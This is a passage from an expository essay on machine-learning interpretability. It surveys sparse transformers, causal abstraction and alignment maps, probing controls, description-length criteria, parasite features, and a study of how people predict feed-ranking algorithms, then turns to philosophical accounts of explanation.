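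In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined how much of a sparse model people can understand. They removed single weights, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that held up reliably. In a separate pair of models with the same design, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4%. Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best case about 85% of the sampled weights had no short rule that passed. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

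*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model that limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. The five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons between the attention steps of each layer and lets only the eight most active pass on a signal. Another language model described each neuron and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with equal loss and 50% for guessing. Across 15 further prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction. The trade-off looks milder than with sparse weights, since cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight in these experiments required a network only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But the sparse model is eight times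 as wide as the dense one it matches, and it has to compute all 8,192 values to find the eight largest. It is therefore simpler only when measured by active parts rather than total size. It is unknown whether these results hold for much larger models.

To interpret the dense models that people already use, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with functions that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The sparse model only approximates the dense one, so anyone who relies on it has to ask where the two differ. Rudin hoped to avoid that question by making the original model simple.

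## The view that an explanation must be simple or it explains nothing

Gao and colleagues used their sparse model to interpret a dense one, which required a translation between the two. Most methods that explain a network in different terms need a similar translation, and a complicated enough translation can make a network appear to match almost any description. A reader learns nothing about a network from an explanation that would have fitted any other network equally well, so there is a reason to want simple explanations even if readers had unlimited memory and patience.

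An explanation of a neural network is flawed if the translation supplies what the network is supposed to contain. The same problem can arise with a one-time pad, which encrypts a 1,000-bit message by flipping some of its bits according to a random 1,000-bit key. Someone who intercepts the encrypted text and is free to choose the key can "decrypt" it into any 1,000-bit message, because every message has a key that produces it. The message then comes from the chosen key, not from the intercepted text.

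### How researchers test for an algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculations inside neural networks and often claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. The network counts as carrying out the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network.

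Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine how much such tests can establish. In one of their tasks, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and it has to supply the name "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The answer is then the other person. To find out whether a network uses this variable, a researcher takes a base sentence, in which the second person gives, and a source sentence, in which the first person gives, and proceeds as follows:

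1. Run the network on both sentences and record the activations of one layer.
2. Apply an alignment map $\phi$ to both sets of activations. The map rewrites each list of numbers as another list of the same length, in which certain positions stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those positions from the source into the base.
4. Reverse the map, put the resulting activations back into the network and let it finish its calculation.

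After the same exchange, the algorithm would have Juana as the giver and output "Kristi". The network passes the test if it also outputs "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes.

Researchers usually find $\phi$ by distributed alignment search, which trains the map on many of these tests so that the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. A high score therefore shows that some map of the permitted kind works, so what the score means depends on which kinds the researcher permits. The strictest choice leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to be located in particular neurons. A linear map, in practice a rotation, lets a variable lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Sutter and colleagues also tried nonlinear maps, using small reversible neural networks.

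### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

The main theorem in the paper drops every restriction on $\phi$ except that it must be reversible. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
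- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to divide among the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the map succeeds by running the algorithm itself. Since the activations identify the input exactly, $\phi$ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and write the result in the assigned positions. After the exchange, the reversed map has the variable from the source and everything else from the base, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. Some setting of the activations leads the network to that answer, and the reversed map produces that setting. The network therefore passes every test, although it only has to compute the last step, from the activations to the answer.

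These assumptions exclude few networks that anyone would want to explain. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost surely give every input its own activations. Language models also seem able to produce every answer in practice, though in theory some with large vocabularies may not be.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Constructing it would take complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and the researchers describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Such maps could still have proved impossible to find by training.

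### High scores on untrained networks

The experiments suggest that training often does find such maps. A small network learned to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, as in earlier research, and this drop seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate judgments. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the drop disappeared. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%, where chance is 50%.

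The task with names gave more extreme results. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% on randomly initialised ones. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability, and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

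A random network doesn't solve the task, so it violates the theorem's last assumption. The problem therefore occurs even in cases the proof doesn't cover. A perfect score doesn't distinguish a network that carries out the algorithm from one that has learned nothing, at least if the map is allowed to be this complex.

Some attempts failed. An algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, perhaps because the maps were too small. In the task with names, the maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, apparently because they had learned particular names rather than whatever distinguishes givers from receivers.

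Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, their conclusions depend on an assumption about how networks store information. If they allow more complex maps, the conclusions may be empty. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

### The earlier problem with probes

Researchers had already met this problem with probes. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe's success may not show that the network represents parts of speech, because the probe could learn the answers itself and use the activations only to identify the word.

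In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 12, and trained the same kind of probe as for the real task to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned the labels, because they were made up afterwards, so success on this control task measures how much the probe can memorise. They called a probe selective if it did much better on the real task than on the control, and found that common probes for the language model ELMo were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than those on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

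Other researchers measured how accuracy changed with a probe's complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate was never resolved and that causal abstraction has revived it.

### Whether a complicated map is always empty

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this worry earlier. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states will do, then running a program is trivial for a physical system, and saying that a brain runs one explains very little. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of this kind. Their paper, whose first author helped develop distributed alignment search, is the fullest reply to the theorem so far. They accept the theorem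 but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless.

One of their examples is a circuit that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The circuit works out whether the left pair matches, and separately works out the final answer from all four items. No part of it works out whether the right pair matches, but this can be inferred by comparing the two results. If the left pair matches and the final answer is "yes", for example, the right pair must match too. With a map that makes this comparison, the circuit counts as carrying out an algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the judgments.

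Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really work this way. Geiger and colleagues reply that it does in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to intervene on the circuit and get the effects the algorithm predicts. They add that a claim can be true in this sense without explaining much. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and a map that bears little relation to how the system works will rarely help them predict this.

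The failure on unfamiliar names fits this account well. It also suggests that researchers can expose some empty explanations without measuring complexity. If a very complicated map still worked on new names, new sentence patterns and new languages, it would be odd to insist that it explained nothing. So the theorem supports a weaker claim than this view makes, namely that an explanation is uninformative if its translation can take any form and nobody has tested it beyond the cases used to fit it.

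Geiger and colleagues also say that the required maps are hard to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true for the copying algorithm, but maps of this kind scored 100% on the task with names. If the difficulty depends on which algorithm a researcher proposes, it is a weak safeguard.

### What a rule has to beat

Simplicity still matters here, because it is evidence that a rule will hold in new cases. Two-part description length makes this precise by adding the bits for a rule to the bits for its exceptions:

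$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{exceptions} \mid \text{rule}).$$

Suppose a network has given yes-or-no answers to 1,000 inputs, and somebody proposes three ways to describe those answers. Recording an exception to a rule takes about 10 bits, because picking out one of 1,000 inputs takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits, and the network's answer needs no extra bits because it is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

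| Description | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Short rule | 60 | 20 | about 200 | about 260 |
| Longer rule | 200 | 2 | about 20 | about 220 |

The longer rule is better than the shortest one because removing 18 exceptions saves more than the 140 bits it adds. The lookup table has no errors but is the worst of the three, and it would have taken 1,000 bits whatever the network's outputs were.

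A short total description is informative because few sets of answers have one. There are $2^{1{,}000}$ possible sets of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but fewer than $2^{261}$ descriptions of 260 bits or less, so fewer than one set in $2^{739}$ can have a description this short. If the language was fixed before such a description was found, luck is an implausible explanation. The network's answers almost certainly contain a regularity, and the rule has captured at least part of it.

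The same accounting could apply to alignment maps, whose bits would count towards the total. An algorithm with one variable is very short by itself, but the total would also include the thousands of adjustable numbers in the neural network that translates it.

This argument constrains the model's behaviour but not its size. If the 1,000 answers had no pattern, almost no description would be shorter than the table, and an explanation could only list them. A simple and faithful explanation is therefore possible only when the behaviour has a short description, though the model may need billions of parameters to produce it.

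Keeping exceptions separate, rather than absorbing them into a longer rule, also lets a researcher identify a network's errors. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can say a network has misrepresented something only if we are willing to prefer a slightly inaccurate account of the network. Suppose a network judges whether faces match but gets one pair wrong. An account that includes this pair as a special case fits the network perfectly, but it implies that the network made no mistake. Under the simpler account, the pair is an exception, so a researcher can call it an error.

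### One virtue among several

Two research groups studied networks that had learned the same algebraic task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They draw on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, consistency, the ability to account for many observations together, and appeal to general laws. They consider three virtues most important for a good explanation: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

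An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can improve it by a small edit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who take the idea from the physicist David Deutsch, define it as a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If one measures both terms in bits, this is two-part description length with the sign reversed, because data to which a rule gives probability $p$ cost $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. In the invented example, the short rule scores about −260 and the longer one about −220. The short rule could still be hard to vary, if getting from one to the other takes many edits and the rules in between are all worse. So an explanation can resist every small change and still be inferior to a quite different explanation.

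Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, a printout of every calculation that a network performs on an input is a valid explanation but not a good one. They call it the straightforward explanation. It is perfectly accurate, falsifiable and causal, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight usually makes no difference to the network's performance. This classification is more careful than saying that a complex explanation explains nothing, and it seems right, because the printout does show how the output came about.

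Different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, just as they do models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions (parsimony), its description length (conciseness) and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The difference affects sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that rewrite a list of activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope each has a recognisable meaning.

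Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 15 from a dictionary of a thousand. The first description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features. But naming a feature takes about 20 bits in the first dictionary and about 10 in the second, so the second description is more concise, at 150 bits rather than 200, before counting the weights. A researcher who counts only active features therefore has a reason to keep enlarging the dictionary and splitting features into narrower ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that earlier work by Ayonrinde and others minimised description length instead, which avoided unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

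They say the field still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity for explanations. They think one approach, compact proofs, covers most of the virtues. It turns an explanation into a guarantee about a network's performance.

### Separating the structure from the meaning of its parts

Even a very short description is useless to a reader who can't tell what its terms mean. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* therefore splits the cost in two. Compositional description length is

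$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_i L(\text{part}_i)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L(\text{interpreting the parts})}_{\text{interpretation}}.$$

The representation cost covers how the parts connect and what each one computes, and depends only on the model. The interpretation cost covers what it takes to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. Breaking a complicated part into simple ones shortens the description of the parts but lengthens the description of their connections, so the shortest representation lies somewhere between one enormous part and a great many trivial ones.

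A new way of dividing a network improves the explanation only if it shortens the representation by at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network takes 900 bits to represent and 100 to interpret. A division that takes 500 and 300 lowers the total from 1,000 bits to 800. Another might take only 300 to represent, but if its parts correspond to nothing familiar and take 800 to interpret, the total rises to 1,100.

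The paper treats faithfulness as a condition that an explanation must satisfy, rather than adding errors to the total. A researcher decides how much error is acceptable, then looks for the least complex explanation within that limit. This is possible because the researcher has the network's exact weights, whereas most sciences have only noisy measurements. The condition applies to every part the explanation covers, so describing each part as "a mathematical function" would not satisfy it, even though that description is short and true.

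The difficult term is interpretation cost, which the paper describes as subjective and offers no general way to calculate. Unlike the argument from alignment maps, this argument needs assumptions about the reader. It is hard to see how it could avoid them, since whether a part has a familiar meaning depends on who is reading.

### The choice of language

Description length is relative to a language. In a language where a single symbol stands for the whole lookup table, the table can be described in one bit, so the length of the symbol's definition should count too. Switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the program describes. That difference matters little for a description of several million bits, but it could change which of two descriptions is shorter if one is 220 bits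 and the other 260.

The result in the invented example depends on an even smaller choice, how the exceptions are encoded. Listing 20 exceptions at 10 bits each uses extra bits to record their order, which doesn't matter. Choosing an unordered set of 20 inputs from 1,000 takes about 138 bits, and choosing a set of two takes about 19. With this more efficient code, the short rule takes 198 bits in total and the longer rule takes 219, so the short rule now has the lower total, even though the network is the same and both codes are reasonable.

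*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* recommends setting a limit on errors, which makes the choice less sensitive to the code. The short rule is wrong about 2% of inputs and the longer one about 0.2%. If a researcher accepts no more than 1% error, only the longer rule and the table qualify, and the longer rule is better under either code. At a limit of 5%, the short rule is best under either code. The decision now depends on the limit, but a limit is easier to defend than a preference for one code, because a person can point to the consequences of the errors.

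This objection is strongest when two explanations have similar lengths. The lookup table would be longer than either rule in any reasonable language, so description length is more reliable for ruling out bad explanations than for choosing between good ones.

### When the true explanation is not linear

Allowing only linear maps is the usual way to keep translations simple. Geiger and colleagues report that, in the network that compares pairs of items, no direct assignment of variables to neurons worked, but a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. Researchers have found linear structure in language models on many other tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and recall of facts. But most of that work assumed linearity from the start, so it offers little evidence about what a linear method would miss.

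At least one kind of network does store information differently. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of an activation encoded the symbol while its magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have given a correct account of these networks a low score. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

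Linearity is also a poor measure of simplicity. A nonlinear code can have a short description, such as "direction gives the symbol and magnitude gives the position", while a rotation of 1,024 activations, which is linear, has 523,776 adjustable angles. Even picking out a single direction takes 1,023 numbers. A limit on description length could in principle allow the short nonlinear account and still exclude a map that contains the whole algorithm. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

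Researchers can also restrict maps in other ways. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires that different variables in the explanation correspond to separate groups of variables in the system. It also penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and changes several variables at once to catch interactions that changing one at a time would miss. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass, and it leaves to future work which valid abstractions are also parsimonious.

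### Simple explanations that are still wrong

Even if complexity can make an explanation empty, a simple explanation that fits isn't necessarily a good one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing data into a zip file doesn't usually make them easier to understand. Like Rudin, they also distinguish matching a model's outputs (behavioural faithfulness) from matching its intermediate steps (explanatory faithfulness). A short rule can match the outputs without matching the steps.

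Sparse autoencoders can produce simple descriptions of a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored automated descriptions of the features, much as Korznikov and colleagues did for neurons. Features from random and trained transformers received similar scores.

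A likely reason is that text already has much structure before any network processes it. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a feature may be active mainly on one word and have a short, accurate description. The score shows that the feature is easy to describe, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it. Running the same method on a random network and comparing the results with those from the trained one, much as Hewitt and Liang did with their control tasks, would answer part of this objection. It would not show whether the network uses the features, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that some features in ordinary autoencoders have little effect on a network's output.

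Changing a feature and watching the output is a more demanding test, but a simple map can pass that too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

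The trick is to define a variable along a direction halfway between the gender unit and the direction that controls the verb. To use invented numbers, suppose that the gender unit holds −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". The verb direction holds −1 for both because both are singular, and a positive value would produce "are". If $g$ is the gender value and $n$ the verb value, the new variable is

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

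For "man", $g+n$ is −4, and for "woman" it is 2. Copying $u$ from the sentence about the woman to the sentence about the man raises $g+n$ by 6. Since the variable lies halfway between the two directions, each direction gets half of the increase. The verb value rises from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are". The test wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural for women.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs. They report finding such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a feature must pass intervention tests to be faithful, but that passing them is not sufficient, even with maps this simple.

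New examples might not expose the problem, because the gender unit would separate other men and women just as well. A better check here is to change the gender unit alone, which would leave the verb unchanged. The same check is harder to interpret in a trained network, where the direction that distinguishes inputs may not be completely inert. The researchers say it is difficult even to define what it means for two directions in a deep network to operate independently.

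## The view that a complex model can be interpretable

On this view, a model is interpretable when its behaviour matches its reader's concepts, and its size matters only if it makes that match worse. People can often predict the behaviour of systems they could never simulate. Most can guess which photographs an accurate image classifier will label "dog", even if it has millions of parameters, because its answers match their concept of a dog. A short formula over pixel values would be much simpler, but few people could say what it would do with a new photograph.

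In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theory and tested it on a large group of people.

### Three conditions for prediction

The theory starts from an older account of mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how a system behaves. To form one, a person notices what the system responds to, combines those observations into a single picture, and uses the picture to predict what the system will do next. Each stage can fail, so the theory attaches a condition to each:

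- **Available.** The concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind in the setting where people meet it. A feed that ranks posts by likes meets this condition because every post displays its likes. A feed that ranks posts by how many bananas the author ate that day does not.
- **Compact.** People can treat the algorithm's behaviour as one concept. "Upvotes minus downvotes" is compact. A classifier that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common is not, even for an expert on dogs.
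- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. This fails if the algorithm makes many mistakes, or if people disagree about what the concept covers, as they do with humour. (The term has nothing to do with the alignment maps of causal abstraction, or with whether an AI system shares human values.)

According to Popowski and colleagues, people accurately predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets all three conditions. None of the conditions is about the number of parameters, but all of them depend on the reader. For example, "content that American hate-speech law permits" might be a compact concept for a specialist in free-speech law and for almost nobody else.

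### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski and colleagues registered their hypothesis before collecting the data. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Some of the algorithms were:

| Algorithm | What it ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse chronological | Time of posting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
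| Factual | How factual a post sounds, as rated by a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas | Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split quality | Writing quality or its reverse, depending on whether a post has more likes than the median | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noisy likes | Number of likes, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant studied a feed for at least a minute, with highly ranked posts at the top and poorly ranked ones at the bottom, but received no description of the algorithm. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs.

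Participants chose correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five algorithms that met every condition and at most 61.6% for each of the other 20.

The contrast between the factual and comma rankings is the most relevant to whether interpretable models must be simple. The factual ranking comes from GPT-4o, a language model far too large for anyone to simulate, yet people predicted it correctly at least 79.6% of the time. A few lines of code could compute the comma ranking, but people predicted it correctly no more than about 60% of the time.

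In the statistical analysis, only the term for meeting all three conditions together was significant, and it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 6.2. There was no evidence that meeting only one or two conditions helped. The paper presents 6.2 as the odds ratio between meeting every condition and meeting none, but that ratio should also include the smaller terms, which would bring it to about 9.

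In an earlier version of the study, Popowski and colleagues classified a ranking by the ratio of likes to views as not compact, but participants predicted it better than the theory allowed. The researchers found that the ratio correlated with other features people were using, and accuracy fell in a follow-up study when they chose posts without those correlations. They left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a ratio of two features is a borderline case of compactness. They report all this, but the clean gap between the groups still comes from algorithms they selected as clear cases. The theory is less well tested on the algorithms in between, which probably include most of those in use.

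### Finding a rule and having one

The comma result is compatible with Lipton's account because the ranking is still simulatable, even though participants found this very simple model hard to predict. Lipton assumes a reader who has the model, whereas these participants had to work out the rule from examples. Anyone who knew that the feed ranked posts by their share of commas could count the punctuation marks and get nearly every answer right. Participants who had fully identified their algorithm's rule, whatever it was, were correct 97.5% of the time. The others lacked a one-line explanation, and Popowski and colleagues suggest that designers can make an unfamiliar concept available by telling users about it.

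A participant can score highly without finding the rule. The factual ranking agreed with a ranking from least to most toxic on 77% of pairs, so a participant who preferred polite posts could have done quite well. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm combined likes, retweets and views, not length. Overall, 8% of participants scored 80% or more but gave a description that matched the true rule weakly or not at all.

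The test also used easy pairs, with one post from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth, so the results provide little evidence about close decisions. A person whose loan application falls just below a bank's threshold needs to understand a close decision.

### How much simplicity is left

The factual ranking is better evidence than the comma ranking. It shows that people can predict an enormous model's behaviour, at least in clear cases, which counts heavily against the claim that a model must be simple for people to predict it. Unlike some other studies, the experiment did not vary a model's size while holding its concept fixed, but one enormous model that people can predict is enough to refute that claim.

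Popowski and colleagues' theory does not require a model to be simple, but its compactness condition keeps a version of the requirement that the model's behaviour be simple to describe. They propose measuring compactness by the description length of the algorithm's intended behaviour. The description uses concepts the reader already has. "Ranks posts by how factual they sound" is short because the reader already knows what factual writing sounds like. Someone without that concept might need a very long definition.

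The reader's concept differs from an unrestricted alignment map, which can account for a successful result by itself. The reader had the concept before seeing the feed and then applied it to new posts. A concept that fitted only the posts in the feed would have failed the test.

The limit on compactness also seems strict. Both halves of the split-quality ranking use a familiar concept, and the rule for choosing between them fits in one sentence, but people could not work it out. About half of participants described their algorithm with a single feature. Those who listed several rarely said how the features combined, which made their theories hard to use or disprove. If people have to learn a model's behaviour by watching it, they may manage only one or two concepts, whatever the model's size.

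This makes the theory hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which summarises, translates, writes code and refuses some requests. A user might have a good concept for each of these tasks, but no single concept covers them all or settles what happens when they conflict.

The theory also doesn't explain the model's mechanism. A participant who predicted the factual ranking perfectly would still know nothing about how GPT-4o arrives at a rating. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that detecting errors often requires knowledge of a system's internals. For example, one could briefly describe the code-writing model that Gao and colleagues studied by saying "it closes every open bracket", but they predicted its failure on long lists by studying its bracket circuit.

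Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes what someone wants explained from what explains it. This answers a possible objection that people care about a model's decisions and not its internals. Someone who has received a decision may not care about the model's parameters for their own sake, but the best explanation of the decision may still draw on them, or on how the model was trained.

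### Whether complexity can make something unexplainable

Philosophers have defended complex models with a more general argument. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable, and that researchers who devised special accounts of explanation for them were reinventing the wheel. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, summarises their argument before criticising it. They examine four influential accounts of explanation:

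- On the deductive-nomological account, one explains an event by deriving it from laws of nature and the prevailing circumstances.
- On the inductive-statistical account, one shows that statistical laws made the event probable.
- On the causal-mechanical account, one traces the causal processes that led to it.
- On the new-mechanist account, one describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result.

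None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. A derivation with a billion steps is still a derivation, and a causal process can have any number of stages. An explanation therefore remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Erasmus and Brunet call this principle the Indefeasibility Thesis: adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

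Every one of these accounts seems to allow the full record of a neural network's calculation to explain its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would agree that such a record is a valid explanation, though they deny that it is a good one. The argument therefore refutes the strongest version of the view that an explanation must be simple, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that networks are interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues themselves separate the question of whether a network is explainable from the question of what would make it interpretable. A proof that nobody could finish reading might explain an output without helping anyone understand it.

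Prasetya objects that the survey leaves out unificationism, an influential account on which one explains phenomena by showing that many of them follow from a few general patterns of reasoning. On this account, complexity can count against an explanation. For example, 1,000 separate derivations of a network's answers to 1,000 questions may each be correct, but they unify nothing, so a single rule that covers 980 of the answers is a much better explanation.

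Unificationism favours having few patterns, but it doesn't require a small network, because the outputs of a network with billions of parameters could follow from a few patterns. There is also no neutral way to decide which account of explanation should settle the matter. Räz notes that philosophers have worked on scientific explanation since the 1940s without agreeing on a theory, and that they soon found the deductive-nomological account inadequate.

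### Explanation as communication

The accounts that Erasmus and colleagues survey describe how an explanation relates to the facts, without considering its audience. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) instead treat an explanation as something a speaker tells a listener, and judge it by what it does for that listener, given what the listener knows.

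In their main example, Bob notices that Alice has a tan and asks why. She replies that she was in Rome. Bob knows that she could have got the tan from the sun in Rome, from a tanning salon, or from both:

$$\text{tan} = (\text{Rome} \wedge \text{sun}) \vee \text{salon}.$$

These three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, five of which produce a tan. In the model that Harding and colleagues propose, "because I was in Rome" is true only if being in Rome helped to cause the tan, which requires sun. That leaves two combinations, one with a visit to the salon and one without. If Bob thought all five equally likely, his probability that it was sunny in Rome rises from 60% to 100%, although Alice never mentioned the weather.

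Suppose instead that Bob knows it rained in Rome all week. Then Alice's answer is false in every situation he considers possible, and he still has no explanation for the tan. The answer is just as short as before, so length is an imperfect guide to how easy an explanation is to use. Alice's answer can be short when Bob can fill in the rest, but a listener who knew nothing about Rome's climate would find a longer one easier. Similarly, a bank might tell a customer "your debt ratio was too high". That is enough for a loan officer, but many customers would be better off with three sentences.

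On this account, an explanation has to identify a cause, not just satisfy the listener. Harding and colleagues discuss a man who takes birth control pills. Learning this might make it less surprising that he isn't pregnant, but it doesn't explain why he isn't, because the pills made no difference. However, the basic listener in their model believes whatever he hears, so a false answer would change his beliefs as effectively as a true one. Someone therefore still has to check an explanation of a neural network against the network itself.

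Some philosophers would give the listener a less central place. Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote, holds that the explanatory facts are the same whoever is asking. He compares conventions of communication to the atmospheric distortion that an astronomer studies in order to see the stars more clearly. Both sides could accept that a network's output has causes that don't depend on the reader, and that a reader's knowledge affects which account of those causes is useful. If "interpretable" means that people can understand something, the point about the reader's knowledge matters more.

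### Different reasons for being interpretable

Even models usually called simple are simple in different ways. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines what it takes to grasp the function a model computes, meaning how its output depends on its inputs across their whole range. He finds that linear models and decision trees share some helpful features, such as being easy to draw when there are few inputs, but that people grasp them in different ways.

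In the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, raising $x_1$ by one raises the output by 2 whatever the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A small tree, by contrast, might return 6 if $x_1$ is at most 5. If $x_1$ is above 5, it returns 10 when $x_2$ is above 3 and 4 otherwise. Raising $x_1$ from 4 to 6 then adds 4 to the output if $x_2$ is 4, but subtracts 2 if $x_2$ is 1. A reader can't infer what the tree does in one region from what it does in another, and so has to start with the whole tree and work down. The tree is still easy to grasp because a short series of yes-or-no tests describes each region.

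Small trees generally aren't linear, continuous or smooth, and their outputs can both rise and fall as an input increases. So none of those properties can be what makes a model interpretable. According to Räz, the only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same output for every input.

Additive models are interpretable for yet another reason. They have the form

$$f(x) = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

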